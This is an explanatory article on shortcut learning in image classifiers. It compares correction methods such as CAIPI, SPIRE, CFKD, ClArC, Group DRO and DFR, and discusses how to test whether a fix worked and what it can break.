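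Cropping is a sensible first choice when a detector can find the object reliably and the shortcut lies well away from it, as with ink beside a mole or the background in wildlife camera photos. The crop should include a margin around the object, and the object's position in the crop should vary during training. The detector has to work on the kinds of images the model will be used on, including those of the sickest patients.

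Masking makes sense when the shortcut is so close to the object that a rectangular crop would include it. The evidence favours loose masks over tight ones, at least for lungs. Masking is a poor choice if the label depends on the surroundings, or if a classifier can predict the label from the mask outlines alone when it shouldn't be able to.

Swapping backgrounds is better than cropping or masking when the finished model must work on ordinary pictures without a detector. It also suits objects that make sense in front of many backgrounds, such as birds and vehicles. Lungs are harder, because pasting them into another patient's chest can produce impossible anatomy. Cropping, masking and swapping won't remove a chest drain from a lung or ink drawn across a mole, so a developer dealing with that kind of shortcut has to change the object itself or find examples without the shortcut.

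## How is what an explanation reveals turned into a correction, and which corrections work best?

An explanation can reveal a feature that cropping and background swapping do not remove. A person or a program can then build training examples in which that feature no longer predicts the label.

### Randomising the region a person marks

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) introduced CAIPI, a method for correcting models that are right for the wrong reason. It shows a person the model's prediction for a picture, together with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is correct but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that region. The program then adds copies of the picture to the training set, with the same label but random content in the marked region.

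Suppose there are two labels, and every training picture has a patch in the corner whose colour matches its label. A person marks the patch in a share *m* of the pictures, and the program makes *k* copies of each marked picture with one of the two colours chosen at random. Half of the copies match by chance, so the share of pictures in which patch and label agree becomes

α = (1 + *mk*/2) / (1 + *mk*).

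If the person marks every picture and the program makes three copies of each, α falls from 100% to 62.5%. In the two-feature model described earlier, the patch would then need to be more than four times as strong as the core feature to dominate. If the person marks only a tenth of the pictures, α is still 88%, and a patch 1.3 times as strong is enough. CAIPI therefore requires the person to mark many pictures, unless a program can find the same region in the others.

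The random content can also become a new shortcut. In the PASCAL photographs, for example, the source tag appeared on horse pictures. If a program replaces the tag with noise and keeps the label, every picture with noise in that corner shows a horse. To avoid this, the developer would have to add the same noise to pictures of other things.

### Balancing objects that appear together

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, built this precaution into a method called SPIRE. Their main example is a classifier that detects tennis rackets in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with the objects outlined. It detected 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without people.

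SPIRE first looks for such dependencies by editing pictures. For each pair of objects, it takes the pictures that contain both, covers one with a grey rectangle, and counts how often the prediction for the other changes. Covering the people changed the racket prediction 63% of the time. Grey rectangles can distort predictions by themselves, but the accuracy gap on unedited pictures also suggests that the model relies on people to recognize rackets.

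Among about 2,700 object pairs, SPIRE found 29 for which the prediction changed at least 40% of the time. For instance, the classifier treated a cat as evidence against a tie. Correlations in the training data are a poor guide to what a model uses. The classifier relied on people to detect toothbrushes, although people are no more common in toothbrush pictures than in others. Conversely, when Plumb and colleagues built training sets with correlations of varying strength for 13 pairs, the models largely ignored the second object in 5 of them, even when the correlation was nearly perfect.

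To correct a dependence, SPIRE adds edited pictures until the two objects are independent. Take 200 pictures, half of them with a racket, in which 90% of the pictures with a person also show a racket:

| | Original pictures | Edited copies added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | None | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 with the person covered, 40 with a racket pasted in | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 40 with the racket covered, 40 with a person pasted in | 90 |
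| Neither | 90 | None | 90 |

SPIRE makes each kind of edit to a fraction (2*p* − 1)/(2*p*) of the pictures in a large group, where *p* is the share of pictures with a person that also show a racket. Here that is 0.8/1.8 of 90, or 40 pictures. Afterwards, half the pictures with a person show a racket, and so do half the pictures without a person. A model also can't predict the label from whether a picture has a grey rectangle or a pasted object, because half of the 80 pictures with a rectangle contain a racket, as do half of the 80 with a pasted object.

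Covering the person with a grey rectangle in every picture that shows a racket would have made the rectangles a perfect sign of a racket. An earlier method by Shetty's team removes either the racket or the person at random from each picture. It would leave 90 pictures with both, 55 with only a person, 55 with only a racket and 110 with neither, so 62% of the pictures with a person would show a racket, compared with 33% of those without.

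SPIRE can't always avoid adding new clues. Suppose the two objects rarely appear together, with 10 pictures of both, 90 of each object alone and 10 of neither. SPIRE then has to paste objects in to make more pictures with both, and cover objects to make more with neither. Every pasted picture contains a racket and no covered picture does, so signs of editing could reveal whether a racket is present. SPIRE still improved accuracy here, so the models apparently didn't rely heavily on those signs.

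Real collections are also less balanced than the example, since only 3% of COCO pictures contain a racket. SPIRE then adds the same number δ of pictures to the "racket only" and "person only" groups, choosing δ so that rackets are equally common with and without people:

both / (both + person only + δ) = (racket only + δ) / (racket only + neither + δ).

With 90 pictures of both a person and a racket, 10 of only a racket, 500 of only a person and 400 of neither, δ is about 55. Rackets then appear in 14% of pictures, whether or not they show a person.

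SPIRE's gains on the full COCO dataset were small. Plumb's team measured average precision, which shows how well a model ranks pictures with an object above those without. It rose from 46.2% to 47.3% on test data reweighted so that the shortcuts didn't help, but fell from 64.1% to 63.7% on the ordinary test data. SPIRE did much better on the task of telling runways from streets, where the model relied on one strong shortcut, the presence of aeroplanes. Average precision on the reweighted data for that task rose from 48.9% to 83.2%.

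### Generating pictures that change the model's answer

CAIPI needs a region to mark and SPIRE needs an object to remove. A shortcut such as the colour tint of a microscope slide offers neither. *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD), which *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced, starts from counterfactual explanations instead:

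1. An image generator alters a training picture as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, such as a medical expert, compares the two pictures and decides whether the altered one really belongs to the new class.
3. If it doesn't, the program adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier and repeats the process if necessary.

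For example, a smile classifier might rely on a watermark that is usually bold on smiling faces and faint on serious ones. The generator may take a serious face and make the watermark bolder until the classifier predicts "smiling". The teacher still labels the face as serious, so CFKD adds the picture to the training set with that label. The training set now includes a serious face with a bold watermark, a combination it had lacked. CFKD can therefore work even when the original data has no examples from the minority groups.

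The teacher only has to recognise a smile, without suspecting the watermark. If the generator adds a real smile, the teacher and the classifier agree. The 2023 version also added these pictures to the training set, but Delzer and Bender leave them out because most would enlarge groups that are already big. The share of altered pictures that the teacher accepts, called *feedback accuracy*, also indicates when to stop training.

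*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) tested several teachers on Squares, a set of artificial pictures. The label is the brightness of a small square, but a classifier can use the brightness of the background as a shortcut. A human teacher, a network trained on unbiased data and a program with masks of the relevant region all improved the classifier. A teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

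The random teacher shows that wrong labels do harm, but it doesn't test whether the choice of pictures matters. A second control does, by having the same image generator make varied copies of the training pictures without trying to change the classifier's answer. On Squares, these copies raised average accuracy across the groups from 51.1% to 54.9%, while CFKD reached 94.5%. They made no difference on three of the other four datasets.

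How well CFKD works depends heavily on the generator that makes the counterfactuals. Bender and colleagues used their own generator, SCE, which tries to change one feature at a time and blocks changes it has already made, so that further counterfactuals reveal other features. On tissue slides from the Camelyon17 dataset, CFKD with SCE raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%. With three other generators, accuracy was 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.4%, no better than without correction.

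### Corrections that add no pictures

Several rival methods change how the network learns or what it does with its internal activations. *Right for the Right Reasons*, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017, penalises the network for being sensitive to regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, use a loss that for one picture is

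−Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₖ)/∂xᵢ)² + γ Σⱼ θⱼ².

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and ŷₖ is the predicted probability. In the second term, Aᵢ is 1 if pixel *i* is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so a gradient of 0.5 adds 0.25λ to the loss on an irrelevant pixel and nothing on the object. The last term penalizes large parameters θⱼ.

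Because the penalty is based on gradients, a network may keep it low and still use the marked region. Plumb's team suspect that this is why such penalties sometimes fail. Results also depend on λ, the penalty's weight. On digits with a misleading grey patch, Koebler and colleagues found that accuracy rose until λ reached about 100,000 and then dropped sharply, because the penalty outweighed classifying the digits correctly.

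*Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC) uses a concept vector for the shortcut. To compute it, the developer needs pictures of one class with and without the shortcut. One version, P-ClArC, replaces the activations *a* at some layer with

*a* − *v*(*v*ᵀ*a*) + *v*(*v*ᵀ*z*),

where *v* is the concept vector, with length 1, and *z* is the average activation for pictures without the shortcut. If *a* is (3, 5), *v* is (0, 1) and *z* is (1, 2), the result is (3, 2). Every picture now has the same amount of the shortcut, and later layers can't use it to tell the classes apart. If *v* also points partly towards a core feature, however, P-ClArC removes some of that as well. Another version, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with a penalty on the square of its sensitivity to *v*, the same quantity whose sign TCAV counts.

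Two other methods use no explanation, but both need to know which group each picture belongs to. *Group DRO*, from Sagawa's team, replaces the average error with the error of the worst group:

minimise, over the network's parameters, the maximum over groups *g* of (average loss on *g* + C/√n_g).

Here n_g is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 1, the extra term is 0.35 for a group of 8 and 0.05 for a group of 392, so training concentrates more on small groups. In practice, the program trains on all groups and gradually raises the weight of those with high losses. Group DRO also needs strong limits on the size of the parameters to stop the network from memorising the small groups.

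*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR), the last-layer retraining mentioned earlier, refits only the final layer, using equal numbers of pictures from each group. It assumes that the network has already learned to extract the core feature but gives it too little weight.

### The April 2026 comparison

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods under difficult conditions. They used five datasets:

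| Dataset | Label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Whether a celebrity is smiling | Boldness of a watermark |
| Blond | Whether a celebrity has blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains breast cancer | Colour tint, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Growth stage of follicles in an ovary | Size of the follicle |

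Every dataset except Follicles has two versions. In the *symmetric* version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of the pictures of both classes, which leaves two minority groups. In the *asymmetric* version, 98% of one class lacks the shortcut and half of the other class has it, which leaves one minority group. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation pictures, so a minority group has eight training and two validation pictures. Follicles keeps its natural imbalance and has 1,507 pictures in all.

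The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on each version and applied every method to that same network. These are the average accuracies over the four groups, in per cent, when the methods that need group labels had the correct ones:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
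| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
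| Mean of the nine | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD came first on six of the nine. It was the only method that helped much on Blond, where the shortcut is a combination of many facial features rather than one simple mark.

CFKD did not help on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the generated tissue images but couldn't find the reason, because nobody knows what a correct counterfactual of a tissue slide should look like. Even on the symmetric version, where CFKD raised the average by 23 points, its worst-group accuracy was 45.9%, below Group DRO's 53.9% and RR-ClArC's 68.7%.

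In most of these tests, DFR had only 32 pictures to learn from, eight from each group. The networks had usually memorised them already, so there was almost no error left to correct. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 pictures and the network initially got 81.6% of them right.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

Bender developed CFKD, and both researchers had worked on the 2025 paper about it. That paper's results for the symmetric datasets and Follicles are mostly identical to these, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

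Some choices in the comparison also favoured CFKD. Its teacher, a network trained on balanced data, judged four altered versions of each picture, or about 4,000 per dataset, which would be a lot of work for a pathologist. The teacher's judgements also determined how long CFKD trained, while the other methods relied on the biased validation set. DFR's inventors recommend using pictures that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender gave it training pictures so that every method had the same data, and they acknowledge that this probably made it perform worse. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here they used it to repair one that had already memorised the minority groups.

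Each dataset has only one starting network, so small differences mean little. CFKD's lead of 1.2 points over DFR on Follicles, for example, comes from a test set of about 150 pictures. The leads of 15 points on symmetric Squares and 9 on asymmetric Blond are less likely to be due to chance. CFKD seems to be the best of the five methods when data are scarce and a reliable teacher is available.

The ranking could easily change with more minority examples. In Roder and Schweighofer's test on the full Waterbirds data, which has 240 minority pictures, DFR beat Group DRO and came close to AutoBackSwap. A better starting network also narrows the gap. On symmetric Camelyon17, Bender's team trained only a final layer on top of UNI, a large network already trained on tissue slides. Average group accuracy was 70.6% without correction, 73.6% with DFR and 75.2% with CFKD.

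The comparison also leaves out the simplest remedy, showing the rare groups more often during training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays where the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time, then tested them on X-rays with the link reversed. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and repeating the rare examples raised it to 0.84.

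Müller and Berens also tried splitting the network's internal representation into one part for the disease and one for sex, with a penalty on any statistical dependence between them. One such penalty, based on distance correlation, reached only 0.49 alone and 0.85 when combined with repetition, so nearly all of the gain came from repetition. On eye scans with an artificial shortcut, adding the penalty to repetition helped more, raising the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98. A developer who knows the groups and has a reasonable number of rare examples should therefore try repetition before anything more elaborate.

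### When nobody knows the groups

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with group labels that they inferred from SpRAy's clusters of heatmaps. For four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond, they couldn't get usable labels at all. For the rest, this is how the average group accuracy changed when they replaced the correct labels with inferred ones:

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
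|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

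On Follicles, RR-ClArC with inferred labels did worse than no correction (72.5%). CFKD uses no group labels, so its results stay the same. It was best on four of these five datasets.

The labels were nearly perfect for Squares but poor elsewhere. In the Smiling data, SpRAy put 30 serious faces in the group with bold watermarks, but only 20% of them belonged there. It also picked up other patterns, grouping Camelyon17 slides by a black bar that covered part of a few images and Blond faces by background colour. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw most of the clusters by hand on plots of the data. They knew what to look for, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut wouldn't.

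The tiny validation groups probably matter more than bad labels, which can't explain why some results improved or why RR-ClArC changed by seven points on Squares, where almost all the labels were correct. With two pictures in a group and four groups in the average, one picture changes the validation score by 12.5 points. The researchers tried many combinations of RR-ClArC's settings and kept the one with the best validation score.

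Such a search can easily select a bad model. Suppose a bad model gets each minority picture right 30% of the time. If the pictures are independent, it gets all four minority pictures in a symmetric dataset right with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so a search through 200 such models would find one or two with a perfect minority score on average. On the Smiling data with inferred labels, one of RR-ClArC's 20 highest-scoring candidates would have done about as well as the best model with correct labels, but a much worse one scored higher on the validation set. Group DRO and DFR have few settings to choose from, which limits this risk.

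### Replacing the human reviewer

A person who has to mark heatmaps or judge counterfactuals one by one soon becomes the bottleneck. Koebler's team give most of this work to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. The expert writes only a short description of each class, such as what an arthritic knee looks like in an X-ray. The method then has five steps:

1. Select the training pictures on which the classifier is most confident, since shortcuts tend to produce confident answers.
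2. Compute a heatmap for each and divide it into a few clusters of high relevance.
3. Show the vision-language model the picture, the clusters and the expert's description, and ask whether each cluster covers something relevant.
4. Have a second model turn its written answers into yes or no.
5. Use the irrelevant clusters as the mask A in Right for the Right Reasons, and retrain.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 knee X-rays in which half of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones carried a hospital tag. Selecting confident predictions worked well, because 56% of the selected X-rays had a tag, compared with 25% of a random sample. The choice of reviewer made a clear difference:

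| Reviewer | Flagged clusters that contained part of the tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

The gains varied by 2 to 9 points between training runs, so the order of the last two is uncertain. Training on equal-sized groups raised worst-group accuracy more than the GPT-4o version did, but unlike the automated review, it noticeably lowered overall accuracy.

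Eighteen people with a background in data science agreed with GPT-4o's choice of irrelevant clusters in 88% of cases and preferred the heatmaps produced after the correction in 86%. Their preference for the later heatmaps is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the training directly penalises sensitivity in the regions that people would object to. The gain in worst-group accuracy is more convincing evidence.

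An automated reviewer can only apply what the expert can put into words, and doctors may recognise some patterns they can't describe. It also has the same limits as heatmaps. For example, a colour tint spread over the whole slide produces no separate cluster to reject. CFKD would suit that case better because it compares two complete pictures. A vision-language model could in principle act as CFKD's teacher, provided the model can recognise the disease.

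### Editing the model without retraining it

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues showed in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (2021) that a single example can be enough to change how a network treats a feature, which helps when a developer can't retrain the model or collect new pictures. They changed the weights of one layer so that it responded to one feature as it had responded to another. A CLIP model had labelled household objects "iPod" when someone attached a paper with that word on it. After they edited the model to treat the written word like a blank area, it classified all six test photographs correctly. Ordinary retraining on the same example also fixed many of the errors, but it tended to cause new ones, such as mislabelling real iPods.

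Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, remove the shortcut from the activations instead. Single neurons often respond to both the shortcut and the core feature, so switching them off would damage the classifier. A sparse autoencoder can separate the two. It is a small network that rewrites the activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers use a few labelled pictures to measure how strongly each feature correlates with the shortcut. They set the 1% most correlated features to zero and convert the rest back into ordinary activations, which the original final layer uses to make the prediction.

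Choosing features by correlation is usually risky, but here the labelled pictures come in equal numbers from each group. The shortcut is therefore unrelated to the label among them, and a feature that tracks the label has no reason to score highly. These are the worst-group accuracies with 25 labelled pictures per group:

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | DFR | Features set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
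| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% |

The shortcut in the skin pictures is a coloured bandage, which appears with half of the benign lesions and almost none of the malignant ones. For ResNet-50, labelled pictures of benign lesions alone were enough to reach 74.3%. This could help a hospital that has no pictures of cancers with bandages.

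More labels help DFR but make little difference to this method on ResNet-50. With 200 labels per group, DFR reached 73.0% on the skin lesions, close to the 74.8% from setting features to zero. On AlexNet, DFR did better on both datasets. Ahsan and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a few features clearly represent the shortcut, as in the ResNet-50 trained on skin lesions. In AlexNet, an older and simpler network, the bird and its background may be too entangled for the autoencoder to separate.

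## How can one tell that a fix worked, and what can it break?

A developer who has retrained a model needs to know whether it still uses the shortcut and whether anything else got worse. Average accuracy is a poor guide to both. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in several ways, then swapped the backgrounds of the test pictures and counted how many answers changed:

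| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group | Answers changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 74.1% | 13.1% |
| Group DRO | 96.5% | 86.3% | 9.6% |
| DFR | 93.8% | 92.2% | 8.4% |
| PEEL | 97.9% | 94.0% | 1.5% |

PEEL, Alavi's own method, here gives every training picture a random background. The minority groups count for only 5% of this average, so ordinary training and PEEL score equally well on it, although their worst-group scores differ by 20 points.

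Worst-group accuracy is more informative but can also be misleading. DFR's is within two points of PEEL's, yet the swap changes more than five times as many of DFR's answers. Because there are only two labels, each time the swap changes an answer, either the original or the new answer must be wrong. DFR seems to have removed only about a third of these errors and spread the rest more evenly across the groups.

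### Do better heatmaps go with better performance?

A heatmap that moves from the edge of an X-ray to the lungs after retraining may not mean that the fix worked. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected to confirm that it does, but found evidence against it in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on two X-ray tasks with a planted shortcut. In the first, the networks had to detect enlarged hearts. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from a Spanish dataset and 10% from a US one, and the test set reversed these shares. In the second, the networks had to detect pneumonia, and the direction of the X-ray beam was the shortcut. The researchers compared ordinary training with methods that use a mask of the relevant region:

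- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the region.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the full picture and of a copy with those pixels shuffled.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these two representations apart, and trains the first network to make that impossible.
- GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons penalise gradients outside the region.

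To score a heatmap, Viviano's team kept its highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contained, and divided the area shared with the mask by the total area that the two covered. For example, if the mask has 1,000 pixels and 600 of the top 1,000 fall inside it, the overlap score is 600/1,400, or 0.43. These are averages over ten networks, using Integrated Gradients:

| Training | Hearts, AUC | Hearts, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
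|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the best AUC and the worst heatmaps. On the heart task, it had the best heatmaps. Masked training had a slightly higher AUC there, but its results varied a lot between runs. Across individual networks, the researchers found no positive relationship between heatmap overlap and AUC on either task. They did find a strong one on artificial images, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner.

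One possible reason is that hospitals and beam directions affect the whole X-ray, including the part inside the mask, so a network can use the shortcut even when it relies on the right region. In the heart task, the masks were also crude circles that left out the edges of the image. The study shows that a developer can't use a better heatmap as a substitute for testing the model, but its datasets were small and its shifts extreme, so heatmaps may still track performance in other settings.

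Information can also move between locations within the network. *Inference Dynamics* runs a network on a picture and on a copy that lacks a certain cue, such as the background. It then replaces the picture's activations at the cue's location with the copy's, one layer at a time. In early layers this removes most of the cue's effect on the prediction, but in later layers it removes little, because the cue's influence has spread to other locations. A heatmap computed from a late layer, as in Grad-CAM, could therefore highlight the bird partly because of information that came from the lake.

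### When fixing one shortcut exposes another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real pictures often have several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture shows a car in the centre and another object on the right, against a background. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as pickup trucks. The background is also either urban (an alley) or rural (a forest road), and so is the object (a fire hydrant or a cow). In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. This gives each label 3,610 training pictures in which both match, 190 in which only the object matches, 190 in which only the background matches, and 10 in which neither does (*GRIT*, 2025).

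Li's team measured how far accuracy falls, in percentage points, when one or both shortcuts don't match:

| Training | Accuracy on the usual mix | Drop, background mismatched | Drop, object mismatched | Drop, both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
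| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO reduced the drop for whichever shortcut it had labels for, but roughly doubled the drop for the other shortcut. CutMix tripled the drop for backgrounds. Li and colleagues also count Chang's method among those that made a shortcut worse, but the change from 15.3 to 16.0 is too small to mean much. The method also helped greatly when both shortcuts were mismatched.

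Methods that guess the groups had the same problem. "Just Train Twice" (JTT) trains a network briefly, then trains a new one with extra weight on the pictures that the first got wrong. After one pass through the data, the first network relied mainly on the background, so JTT corrected that reliance and increased the drop for objects to 13.3 points. After two passes, the first network relied about equally on backgrounds and objects, and JTT reduced the drop for objects to 5.3 points but increased the drop for backgrounds to 23.3.

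The team also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. The researchers put a transparent watermark on every validation picture to make a test set called ImageNet-W. The watermark lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Even CLIP models became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons, perhaps because watermarked cartons are also common in pictures from the web.

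To compare corrections, Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50. They measured reliance on backgrounds by the background gap on ImageNet-9:

| Training | Fall in accuracy with watermark, all classes | Rise in accuracy with watermark, cartons | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4 | 30 | 5.2 |
| Background augmentation | 25.0 | 36 | 4.7 |
| Texture augmentation | 25.9 | 36 | 5.7 |
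| Watermark augmentation | 5.8 | 14 | 5.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 3.8 |

Li's team conclude that background augmentation, a form of background swapping, makes models rely more on the watermark, which stays in the picture when the background changes, but the evidence is weak. *SwordBench* (2026) notes that the ImageNet validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the rise from 30 to 36 points amounts to three pictures of cartons. Across all classes, the watermark did slightly less damage after background augmentation than before. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence that fixing one shortcut can make another more harmful.

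The proposed remedy, *Last Layer Ensemble*, is for developers who know what the shortcuts are but have no labels for them. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of alteration and one for unaltered pictures, all on top of the same network. A small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles and weights the layers' answers accordingly. Li and colleagues use separate layers because the alterations can conflict. For example, changing a picture's texture can make a watermark easier to see. A single final layer trained on all the altered and unaltered pictures did worse on ImageNet, with a rise of 18 points on cartons and a background gap of 5.1.

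### Why an untouched shortcut can do more damage

Alavi repeated the UrbanCars experiment in 2026 and got a similar result. JTT reduced the drop for backgrounds from 8.3 points to 1.2 but increased the drop for objects from 10.1 to 16.4. Randomising both shortcuts brought every drop to about two points or less.

Alavi also added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Randomising only the backgrounds lowered accuracy on birds with a mismatched watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising only the watermarks lowered accuracy on birds with a mismatched background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with only the backgrounds randomised, to 85.8% with only the watermarks randomised, and to 98.2% with both randomised.

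A simple linear model explains how a group can get worse while the worst case improves. Each feature adds its strength to the score for the right answer if it matches the label, and subtracts it otherwise. The model is right if the total is positive. Suppose the core feature has strength 2, the background 3 and the watermark 2.5:

| Picture | Before | After randomising backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
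| Both shortcuts match | 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| Only the background is mismatched | 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| Only the watermark is mismatched | 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both are mismatched | 2 − 3 − 2.5 = −3.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The model starts to misclassify pictures with a mismatched watermark. The watermark has no more influence than before, but the background no longer outweighs it. A larger drop in accuracy on one group therefore doesn't prove that the model relies more on that shortcut. To test that, the developer has to change the watermark itself and measure the effect on the model's scores.

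The altered training pictures can cause harm too. In another of Alavi's tests, 5% of the edits pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. With only backgrounds randomised, this lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Edits can also leave the shortcut in place. Edits made by an image generator almost never damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the type of background. On ordinary Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 80.0% with generated edits and 93.5% with exact ones.

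### How removing a shortcut can lower accuracy

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a shortcut can cause errors even if the shortcut adds no information to the core features. The paper studies linear regression with a list of core features *z*, a target *y* = θ·*z* and a shortcut *s* = β·*z*. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The model uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent tends to find.

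In one of their examples,

*y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃ and *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃.

The only training example is *z* = (1, 0, 0), for which *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Without the shortcut, the model puts a weight of 2 on *z*₁ and predicts 2*z*₁. With the shortcut, it can put a weight of 1 on each of *z*₁ and *s*, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

*z*₁ + *s* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃.

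The training example contains no information about *z*₂ or *z*₃. By using the shortcut, the model happens to get the right weight for *z*₂ and a badly wrong one for *z*₃. Two new inputs show the effect:

| Input | True value | Prediction with shortcut | Prediction without shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

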